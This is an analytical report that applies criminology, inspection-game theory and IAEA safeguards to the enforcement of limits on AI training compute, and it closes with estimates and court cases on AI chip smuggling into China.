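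Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, evaluated HOPE in a randomised trial of 493 probationers, with 330 in HOPE and 163 on ordinary probation. Over one year, police arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new offences and 47% of the others. On average, HOPE probationers failed 13% of their drug tests and missed 9% of their appointments, compared with 46% and 23% for those on ordinary probation. They also received about half as many days of incarceration. Judges in the wider programme imposed jail terms of different lengths, and the length made no difference to later violations.

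These results made HOPE a model for programmes across the United States, but a larger trial did not reproduce the fall in crime. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, randomised 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. In the HOPE group, 40% were arrested again, 25% had their probation revoked and 28% were reconvicted. The figures under ordinary probation were 44%, 22% and 26%. HOPE also cost more. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) notes that a separate trial in Delaware had results consistent with these.

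Lattimore and colleagues rated the sites' adherence to the model as good to excellent, so poor execution doesn't explain the difference. Ordinary probation may have worked better at these sites than in Hawaii. In two of the four sites, only 9% and 13% of people on ordinary probation had it revoked, which left little room for improvement. In one site, probation officers could already impose short jail stays themselves. Hawaii's results also weakened over time. A later follow-up found new charges against 42% of HOPE probationers and 47% of those on ordinary probation, a difference that was not statistically significant, although revocations were still much lower under HOPE.

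Even in the four-site trial, HOPE changed the behaviour that officers checked most closely. 30% of HOPE probationers missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44% of the others, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018). Drug tests at the follow-up interviews also found less drug use. But officers had no better means of detecting a burglary than before, and overall arrests hardly fell. Similarly, frequent inspections might make a company follow the rules at its declared data centres without discouraging it from building a secret one.

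### Companies and their inspectors

Research on companies is thinner and harder to interpret. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. Of the measures that authorities used alone, including laws and punitive sanctions, only regulatory policy (which includes inspections) had a significant deterrent effect on companies. That effect varied with the type of study and how researchers measured it. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research reviews, rates its confidence in this review as "low". The lack of a significant effect from sanctions may therefore be due as much to weak studies as to sanctions failing to deter.

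Schell-Busey and colleagues think combining measures is more promising. They point to responsive regulation, in which an authority starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures if a company resists, and to police work against gangs. Nagin describes the best-known example, Boston's Operation Ceasefire. Police called gang members to meetings and warned them that serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Other cities copied the approach. Early estimates of its effects were very large, but later ones are much more modest.

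*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that tested whether more inspections would make factories pollute less. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and studied 960 industrial plants. For a random group of plants, they doubled the inspection rate and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but they increased their compliance only slightly.

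The main explanation is that the random visits mostly reached plants that were breaking the rules by less, and the regulator reserved costly penalties largely for extreme polluters. The regulator normally concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst suspects might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group, so doubling the number of inspections fell well short of doubling the expected penalty.

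In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The regulator achieved this with poor information about plants' pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake by counting visits. A hundred more inspections of declared data centres would add little deterrence if inspectors chose the sites without regard to suspicion, or if a violation led only to a warning letter. Detection is also harder for AI, because Gujarat's regulator knew where the factories were, while enforcers looking for covert development must first learn that a site exists. Money could be better spent on tips from employees, chip records or power data than on more visits.

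### What people believe about the risk

Surveys find that people who think punishment is more certain report less offending, or less intention to offend. This may be partly because offending changes people's beliefs about the risk. Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes Nagin's 2013 review, which found that experienced offenders think the risk is lower than novices and non-offenders do, and that people revise their estimates after they are caught or escape capture. A burglar may think arrest is unlikely because he has committed many burglaries without being arrested.

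People's beliefs about punishment follow changes in the law to some extent. Hjalmarsson, whose study is another of Nagin's five, used an American survey that asked young men how likely they were to go to jail if they stole a car. Their average estimate rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which adult courts would try them, but she found no convincing evidence that they then committed fewer crimes. A change in perceived risk may have to be larger or more personal than this to affect behaviour, and registration in a DNA database produces a change that is both.

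Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes an argument by Durlauf and Nagin that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. If offenders think detection is very unlikely, a small increase in that estimate could then have a large deterrent effect. This might explain why some police campaigns work better than the actual change in risk would suggest. A laboratory with security experts on its staff would be less likely to make this error, and a government with its own intelligence service even less likely.

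A penalty can also change what people believe about the consequences of breaking a rule. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. They counted late arrivals for four weeks, and then six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the study ended after week 20.

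Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals each per week. They averaged about 16 while the fine was in force and almost 19 in the four weeks after it ended. Lateness didn't increase at the four centres that never had a fine. Detection was certain throughout, because a teacher had to wait with the child.

Gneezy and Rustichini argue that before the fine, parents who came late too often risked an unknown response, perhaps even their child's exclusion, because their contract didn't cover lateness. They think the fine led parents to believe that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and that parents still believed this after the fine ended. They don't claim that fines always backfire, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

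A modest fixed fine for exceeding an AI training cap could encourage violations, because a developer that had feared losing its chips or licence might conclude that it could simply pay to break the rule. The first few cases would matter a great deal, since if one company settled for a small sum, the others would expect to do the same.

### Rare, planned violations

The weak results on severity are the least likely to apply to covert AI development. Hawken and Kleiman based the case for HOPE on the idea that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who respond poorly to distant and unlikely threats. Executives who can plan a data centre years in advance can also work out how much prison or confiscation would hurt them. The sentencing studies also mostly tested increases in penalties that were already heavy. But nobody has shown that executives respond strongly to severity, and the corporate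 review does not support the idea.

Better detection would probably discourage covert projects too, but the size of the effect could be very different. The estimates for crime come from common offences, where a fall in the total counts as success. If ten laboratories were ready to start covert projects and better detection reduced that number by 42%, the largest effect found in the Danish study, about six would still go ahead. An average across thousands of offenders also can't show whether the risk of being caught would stop one particular laboratory that expects an enormous gain.

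Enforcers would also have few chances to show that they catch and punish violations. A HOPE judge could show within weeks that he would carry out his threats, because probationers often broke minor rules and he punished them each time. Under a ban on dangerous AI, years might pass without a known violation, and outsiders couldn't tell whether everyone was complying or inspectors were missing violations. One possible substitute is a public test in which inspectors search for decoy sites and an independent body reports how many they found and how long it took.

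Being caught can harm an offender before any court acts. Nagin suggests that arrest deters partly because of how friends, family and employers react, and that their reactions may be far worse for the offender than the legal penalty. An AI company caught running a secret project could similarly lose investors, customers and researchers within days. If a secret government programme were exposed, the public might instead treat its staff as patriots.

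## What changes when inspectors and violators anticipate each other?

Becker's condition assumes that the chance of punishment is fixed. But inspectors have limited budgets and tend to inspect less when they expect everyone to comply. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a thinking opponent's behavior as a fixed probability, like the chance of rain. Game theorists model such cases with the inspection game, which grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, according to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*.

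### Solving the game

A laboratory decides whether to break a rule, and an inspector decides whether to visit, without either knowing the other's choice. If the laboratory breaks the rule, it gains b if the inspector stays away and loses F if the inspector visits, because a visit always uncovers the violation. A laboratory that complies gets zero. The inspector loses c on each visit and L, which is larger than c, on each missed violation.

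| | Laboratory complies | Laboratory violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Laboratory 0, inspector −c | Laboratory −F, inspector −c |
| Inspector stays away | Laboratory 0, inspector 0 | Laboratory b, inspector −L |

No pair of fixed choices by the inspector and the laboratory is stable. If the laboratory always complied, the inspector would save money by staying away. The laboratory would then violate, the inspector would return, and the laboratory would go back to complying. The only stable outcome (the Nash equilibrium) is for both to be unpredictable, with the inspector inspecting and the laboratory violating at rates that leave neither with anything to gain by changing.

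If the inspector visits with probability p, a violating laboratory expects (1 − p)b − pF. This is zero when

p = b/(b + F)

which is the same threshold as V/(V + F) for a violator who loses everything on discovery. If the laboratory violates with probability q, a visit costs the inspector c, and staying away costs qL on average. These are equal when

q = c/L

If b is 10, F is 40, c is 1 and L is 50, the inspector visits 20% of the time and the laboratory violates 2% of the time. Nobody has to choose at random to produce these rates. With 50 laboratories, the 2% rate could mean that one of them is violating in any given period and the inspector doesn't know which.

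These rates assume that a visit always exposes a violation. If a visit has a 25% chance of exposing a well-hidden violation, the inspector has to visit 80% of the time to keep the laboratory indifferent between complying and violating. The violation rate also rises to 8%, because each visit is worth less to the inspector. If the chance of exposure falls below 20%, even constant visits won't deter the laboratory at this penalty.

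### The paradox of penalties

If the government doubles the penalty F to 80, the inspection rate falls to about 11% and the violation rate stays at 2%. This is Tsebelis's paradox of penalties. He accepts that a harsher penalty may reduce violations at first, but once the police notice the improvement, they cut back on enforcement and violations return to their old level. In this example, undetected violations rise slightly, from 1.6% to 1.8%, and the extra losses cancel out the inspector's savings from making fewer visits.

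Rewarding compliance has the same result in Tsebelis's model, because a reward also changes only the potential violator's payoffs. Tsebelis argues that a government has to change the monitoring agency's payoffs to reduce violations. Halving the cost of a visit would halve the violation rate to 1%, with no increase in visits. In this model, cheaper verification of AI chips could therefore reduce violations more than longer prison terms would.

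L is the inspector's own loss from a missed violation, which may be much smaller than society's. If inspectors feel only a tenth of the harm, L falls from 50 to 5 and the violation rate rises from 2% to 20%. A missed violation of a ban on superintelligence might do enormous harm to society, and an inspectorate that felt all of it would tolerate almost no violations. But the officials who decide how many visits to fund will mostly feel it through their careers and budgets, and they might leave before a missed project came to light.

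The paradox can disappear if inspectors benefit from the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare-dodging. An AI inspectorate that kept the fines it imposed would have a similar reason to look for violations, but it would also have a reason to accuse innocent companies.

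The opposite can happen when punishment hurts the enforcer. Suppose trade sanctions against a violator would cost the enforcing government 25 in lost trade. Finding a violation then saves it only 25 of the 50, so the violation rate doubles to 4%. If the sanctions would cost it more than 49, the government would prefer not to look at all. A tougher sanction can therefore increase violations if most of the extra cost falls on the country that imposes it.

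Delegating monitoring creates another difficulty. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that hires someone else to monitor and sees only how many offenders they catch. A low number could mean that few people offended or that the monitor hardly looked. Member states would have the same problem with an international inspectorate that reported no violations. The paper finds that when the authority sees only this number, a higher expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can get from the monitor. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model one AI system auditing another during training and find that stronger penalties for wrong answers also weaken the incentive to audit.

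Tsebelis took the lack of clear evidence that harsher penalties reduce crime as indirect support for his theory. Some later sentencing studies don't fit that explanation. In Lee and McCrary's Florida study, the heavier penalties that people face once they turn 18 hardly deterred them from crime. The police had no reason to patrol less when one person turned 18, so something other than a response by the police must explain the result.

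### Inspectors who can commit

The paradox depends on inspectors being free to cut back. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, assumed instead that the inspector could announce a random inspection rate in advance. Suppose the inspector in the example above promises to visit 21% of the time. Violating would then give the laboratory an expected payoff of 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 40, or −0.5, so it complies. Violations fall from 2% to zero, and the inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.21.

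With this commitment, a harsher penalty is useful again. If F is 80, a promise to visit 12% of the time is enough, and the government can inspect less without any increase in violations, as Becker expected. A harsher penalty also helps an inspectorate that is short of staff. If it can visit only 15% of the time, the laboratory expects to gain 2.5 from violating when the penalty is 40, but to lose 3.5 when it is 80.

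Inspectors will find it hard to keep to a promised inspection rate, because once every laboratory complies, each visit costs money and finds nothing. Tsebelis argues that police can't sustain a high rate of enforcement for the same reason, since they will want to do less once the public stops offending. He and Maschler therefore disagree mainly about whether something can hold inspectors to the rate they chose. A treaty could do so by fixing a minimum rate, paying for the visits in advance and drawing the sites by public lottery.

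Repeated play can also give the inspector a reason to keep its promises. Skipping one promised visit saves the inspector 1. If laboratories noticed and stopped believing the promise, the inspector's average loss would return from 0.21 to 1 in every later period, and the added losses would exceed the saving within two periods. But this works only if laboratories can see whether the visits take place. Spy agencies would probably do much of the searching for covert sites, and they can't publish their search rates without helping violators to hide. There must also be later periods in which the inspector can regain control, and a successful breakout might leave none.

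Committing to a fixed number of visits works poorly if the laboratory can count them. Suppose that an inspector has one visit to use over two months, and the gain and penalty are still 10 and 40. If the visit comes in the first month, the laboratory knows that it can safely violate in the second. Under the formula in von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of only one in six, and otherwise save the visit for the second. Even when the inspector commits to this schedule, the laboratory complies only while a visit remains. An inspector with enough staff for two visits could instead visit each month with an independent probability of 21%. The laboratory would then comply in both months, and the inspector would make fewer than half a visit on average.

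Von Stengel's model also covers violations that build up gradually. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last is the most valuable because it completes a bomb. The inspector usually can't know how many thefts have already succeeded, but the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on that number. Someone taking a few chips a month from declared data centres would pose a similar problem.

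False alarms give inspectors a further reason to cut back. Avenhaus models treaty verification as a game that ignores the expense of inspections but in which a false accusation harms both sides. If the state always complied, inspections could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would do better to stop. Steady compliance is therefore not an equilibrium in that game. It becomes one if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces in advance how sensitive the test will be, which also fixes the rate of false alarms.

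One drawback of committing to a rate of random visits is that those visits don't use what inspectors already know, as the Gujarat experiment showed. A treaty could set a modest random rate at every declared site, so that every site stays at some risk, and leave inspectors free to spend the rest of their time following tips and intelligence to sites they suspect.

### Testing the paradox in the laboratory

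Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds with changing partners. In each round, a potential thief could gain 5 points by stealing from another participant, who lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one potential thief and received 10 for finding a theft.

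The penalty for a thief was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 in the other 15, and some sessions began with the harsher penalty. The inspectors' costs and rewards never changed, so the test isolated the effect of the penalty. If everyone had played the equilibrium, the harsher penalty would have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%.

In his 2006 slides on the experiment, Rauhut estimates that the harsher penalty reduced thefts by about 21 percentage points and inspections by about 15. Inspectors responded as Tsebelis predicted, but much more weakly, so the harsher penalty kept much of its effect. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people don't reason as well as the theory assumes.

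One reason may be that people adjust slowly. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, another analysis of an experiment with 196 people, Rauhut (2009) found that participants learned slowly in these situations. Fifteen rounds may not have been long enough for inspectors to cut back fully, whereas a permanent agency has years to notice that its inspectors find nothing. Companies with lawyers and analysts may also reason more like the players in the theory than students do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a new penalty would work at first than that it would still work ten years later.

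Other experiments also found that penalties work, but they test the paradox less directly. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) found that fines reduced violations, but theory already predicted this for its version of the game. In a repeated game between employers and employees, Nosenzo and colleagues let employers punish or reward employees after each round. Penalties and rewards reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when no inspection was required.

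### Nuclear safeguards and their equivalents for compute

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has turned these ideas into working targets. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount before the state could turn it into a weapon. The usual goals are to detect it within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

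These goals rest on the "conversion time", the time a state needs to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's definition, which leaves out the time needed for transport and assembly. It also assumes that the state has planned the whole sequence to keep the risk of discovery low until it has at least one device. For AI, a similarly cautious assumption would be that the secret data centre already has power and cooling, and that the violator moves the chips last. The time available for detection would then be little more than the length of the training run.

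A significant quantity of compute must be defined by both the number of chips and how long they run, because a small cluster can do the same work as a large one if it runs for longer. The table applies the IAEA's three time limits to the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations. The figures are original calculations based on the H100's rated speed.

| Time allowed for detection | H100s that reach the cap at full speed | H100s that reach it at half speed |
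|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 390 | 780 |
| 3 months | 130 | 260 |
| 1 year | 32 | 64 |

An inspectorate that checked every site monthly would therefore need to notice the loss of about 400 chips, worth roughly $12 million at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price. With yearly checks, it would need to notice the loss of 32. Both thresholds would have to fall as training methods improved. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, 130 chips could do in a month what took 390 chips a month the year before.

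The comparison has weaknesses. The IAEA's quantities are based on the physics of a bomb, while the 10^24 cap is a legal limit, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Also, unlike plutonium, chips don't have to be removed to be misused. A laboratory can run a forbidden job on declared chips overnight and have every chip in place when the inspector arrives. Counting chips would catch theft, but inspectors would also need reliable records of what the chips had run.

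The third part of the system is a target for detection probability. When the IAEA inspects declared material, it aims for a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of detecting a diversion within the period the inspection covers, depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. In the inspection game, the penalty must exceed four times the gain to deter a violation at a 20% chance of detection, but only a ninth of the gain at 90%. An AI inspectorate that expected weak sanctions would therefore have to aim for the top of this range.

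Frequent inspections aren't always necessary. Avenhaus considers a facility that gets a thorough inspection at the end of each year, which is certain to expose any violation, and asks when it's worth adding quicker checks in between. In his model, a violating state gains more the longer it goes undetected. If the penalty exceeds what the state could gain in a full year, it complies without extra checks, and adding them would only cause false alarms. But this assumes the state can still be punished at the end of the year. A state whose covert AI project succeeded in four months might be impossible to punish by then, so checks during the year would be essential.

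These probabilities are for material that a state has declared. Inspectors can't calculate the chance of finding a hidden facility without knowing how many exist or how well they are hidden. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* reports that, for such facilities, IAEA presentations suggested setting targets for how often the agency carries out particular analyses and, where possible, field visits. An AI inspectorate could similarly promise to review satellite images or electricity data every month, but a potential violator would still have to guess the chance of detection.

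### When violators redesign

The basic game stops when the inspector finds a violation, but a company might respond by changing its methods and carrying on. Jin, Sokol and Wagman model this in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, a regulator commits to a detection technology. After each detection and sanction, a firm decides whether to pay for a redesign. If it does, the regulator must then detect the modified violation.

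When sanctions are limited, the firm either complies from the start, violates until the regulator recognises the violation and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. Better monitoring can move a firm from endless redesign to stopping after the first detection, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, extra monitoring may produce more cases without reducing total harm.

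An example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows why. Suppose a violation earns a company 1 a month, each detection brings a fine of 2, and each redesign costs 3. A redesigned violation is then worthwhile if it lasts more than five months on average. If the regulator takes a year to find each version, the company redesigns every time. If better monitoring cuts this to six months, the regulator handles twice as many cases and collects twice as much in fines, but the company still redesigns every time. At four months, redesign no longer pays, so the company stops after the first detection. To prevent even the first violation, the regulator would have to find it within two months.

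The company can use AI too. If AI cuts the cost of a redesign from 3 to 1, the limit falls from five months to three, and a regulator that takes four months is no longer fast enough. In Jin and colleagues' model, the regulator also has to invest more to deter a company that can redesign cheaply.

They also find that false alarms matter as much as detection when there are too few people to review an AI monitor's alerts. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 computing jobs a day, of which 10 are forbidden. It flags 90% of the forbidden jobs and 1% of the lawful ones, so reviewers receive about 109 alerts, 9 of them correct. If they can check only 50, picked at random, they will find about four forbidden jobs on average. If the monitor flagged all 10 forbidden jobs, they would still find only between four and five. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would leave about 19 alerts, so the reviewers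 could check every alert and find all nine forbidden jobs that were flagged.

If inspectors found a large, forbidden training run, an AI developer might split the next one across several sites or switch to a method that the rules didn't mention. But the model applies best to a regulator that can only fine a developer and order it to stop. A regulator that seized the chips after the first detection would make the next attempt much more expensive, since the developer would have to buy a new cluster in secret.

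## What does the smuggling of AI chips show about deterrence?

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing so far to a real test of deterrence in AI. They restrict something developers need, violators hide what they do, and courts can imprison them. Even so, smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand of these chips into China.

### The rule and its enforcer

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for shipping advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rule a year later. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that sellers also need a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or parent company is in China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department extended the requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier rules, but it relented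 in July. Since January 2026, BIS has considered some applications to sell the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

According to BIS's *Penalties*, each criminal violation carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose an administrative fine of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can ban the violator from exporting. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, has said these fines are too low to deter, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

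The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small for its task, which covers many other goods besides chips. Its enforcement unit has 299 posts, including 25 officers abroad, and $122 million a year, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, the testimony to Congress by its head, Kessler (2026). He asked for 669 posts, $301 million and 65 officers abroad because his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. Congress is also considering new laws, including a Chip Security Act against smuggling, which is in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

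Kessler told Congress that many businesses used to regard export controls as a cost of doing business, much as the parents in Haifa came to regard the day-care fine. He believes this has changed. BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but penalties measure enforcement, and smuggling may have grown faster.

### Counting the smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates how many chips smugglers moved to China through the end of 2025. The institute started with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations, and left out attempts that had clearly failed. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, equal in computing power to 282,000 H100s because many were newer and faster than the H100.

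Nearly nine-tenths of this computing power comes from two cases. In the larger, which accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents, prosecutors say an American manufacturer sold servers to a front company. The other, which accounts for 111,000, involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has established publicly where the other 50,000 are. Megaspeed says it follows the law, and the Justice Department was still investigating in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

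Epoch AI then adjusted the list's total both up and down. It lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Megaspeed, it allowed for the possibility that anywhere from none to all of the missing chips went to China. It also cut the whole list's total by about a fifth to account for reporting errors.

Epoch AI corrected its estimate upward to account for smuggling that no journalist or official had noticed. It assumed that the known cases covered about 25% of the total, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. It had no direct measurement of this share, so it based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

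The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. The total smuggled would be about 190,000 if the known cases were 80% of it, 600,000 if they were 25%, and 1.5 million if they were 10%. Epoch AI's full calculation from the cases gives almost the same spread, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

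Epoch AI's second method starts from the black market inside China. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, because dealers have to advertise to find customers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, usually about 200 to 12,000. It then added roughly a fifth for chips users had obtained without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

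Epoch AI combined the two methods, giving more weight to the first, and estimated a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China. The combined range is narrower than the range from either method alone because averaging two uncertain estimates tends to cancel some of their errors. But both methods draw on some of the same press reports, so their errors may not cancel as well as Epoch AI assumed in its calculation.

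ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower median for 2025 than Epoch AI does, 312,000 H100-equivalents against 480,000. The two ranges overlap widely, but both estimates borrowed from an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

### Three enforcement cases

Alan Hao Hsu, who owned the Houston company Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Prosecutors allege that in a related scheme, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an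 invented brand. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first led investigators to Hsu, but investigators traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China and seized over $50 million in chips and cash. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison.

The second case is the largest on Epoch AI's list. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that brokers repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, at least $510 million worth went over a few weeks in April and May 2025. BIS had put shipments to the buyer on hold long before prosecutors announced charges in March 2026. Before an official came to inspect the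 servers in December 2025, the brokers filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, and surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

One of the brokers, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The main export charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The two others charged are a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who has not pleaded guilty, and a sales manager, who is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

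Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, paid $252.5 million to settle a case over equipment it sent to China through South Korea. BIS concluded that American export rules still applied to the equipment after work was done on it in South Korea. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions, and Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* notes that most settlements are smaller. The case did not involve AI chips, but it shows that BIS will impose the maximum fine on a company that can pay it.

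These cases also show how long detection and punishment can take. Police arrested Hsu about seven months after his exports began. The server scheme began around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the charges. In October 2026 the FBI and other agencies were pursuing another case against a Californian businessman, Greg Lui, who allegedly sent $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). His company does not appear on Epoch AI's list from April, so at least some smuggling that seemed undetected then has since come to light.

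Peters has asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing such cases from five years to ten (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). That would make smugglers more likely to be punished eventually.

### What share did anyone detect?

The 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list are 43% of its median estimate of the total. Without Megaspeed, which is only under investigation, the share falls to 26%. The Super Micro case accounts for 21% of the total, but only about 4% if one counts just the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China.

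The 26% is close to the 25% that Epoch AI assumed, but it does not confirm that assumption, because Epoch AI used it to calculate the total. The estimate from dealers avoids most of this circularity. The known cases, excluding Megaspeed, come to 24% of that estimate, with a range of 7% to 74%.

A detection share is also only meaningful over a stated period. Based on Epoch AI's yearly figures, the average smuggled chip had been in China for about a year when the estimate came out, so 25% is very roughly the share detected within a year. At a steady rate of detection, the share would be about 9% over four months.

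The share of smuggled chips that is detected also differs from a smuggler's chance of being caught. One very large case, Super Micro, accounts for most of the detected chips apart from Megaspeed's. If that case had not been discovered, the detected share would have been about 5%, even though the number of known smugglers would hardly have changed. Large schemes may be easier to find, so a trader moving fifty chips could be much less likely to be caught than a group moving fifty thousand.

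### Would a smuggler expect to make money?

Whether a penalty deters a smuggler depends on the markup. In Epoch AI's cases where the purchase and resale prices are known, one dealer bought chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million, a markup of 28%, and another roughly doubled his money. The table applies Becker's condition to a smuggler who buys $100 million worth of chips. It assumes that customers pay in advance, that there are no other costs, and that the only penalty is one fine of $200 million, twice the purchase price. The last column is for a smuggler who has only $20 million to lose besides the profit.

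| Markup | Profit | Chance of punishment needed if the smuggler can pay the full fine | Chance needed if the smuggler can lose only the profit and $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | $28 million | 14% | 58% |
| 50% | $50 million | 25% | 71% |
| 100% | $100 million | 50% | 83% |

If the real chance of punishment is around 25%, the maximum fine would deter a rich company from smuggling at the lowest markup, but not at the highest. It would not deter a smuggler with few assets at any of the three markups. Hao Global fits that description well, since the US Attorney called it a shell company with virtually no assets (KEDT (2025)).

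At a 50% markup and a 25% chance of punishment, the total penalty must exceed $200 million to deter smuggling, but a smuggler with few assets can lose only $70 million financially. Prison would have to seem at least as bad to him as losing the other $130 million. If ten people shared the profit and the risk equally, each would have to dread prison as much as losing $13 million. Large conspiracies may therefore be easier to deter than lone smugglers, provided that all their members can be brought to court.

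Many people involved in smuggling AI chips are unlikely to be punished. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so dealers there risk little beyond the money they have paid for a shipment. A broker who stays out of countries that cooperate with American prosecutors is also fairly safe. For these people, the chance of punishment could be close to zero even if investigators discovered every shipment.

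Fines have been small compared with the value of the trade. At the price in the Super Micro case, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the chips smuggled in 2025 would have cost $8.5 billion by Epoch AI's median estimate. All the penalties that BIS imposed that year come to less than 4% of this, including $95 million from Cadence Design Systems over chip-design software. The comparison leaves out prison sentences and seized goods, and penalties for chips smuggled in 2025 will continue to arrive for years. But a dealer with a markup of 28% or more could have paid a 4% charge on every sale and still made a profit.

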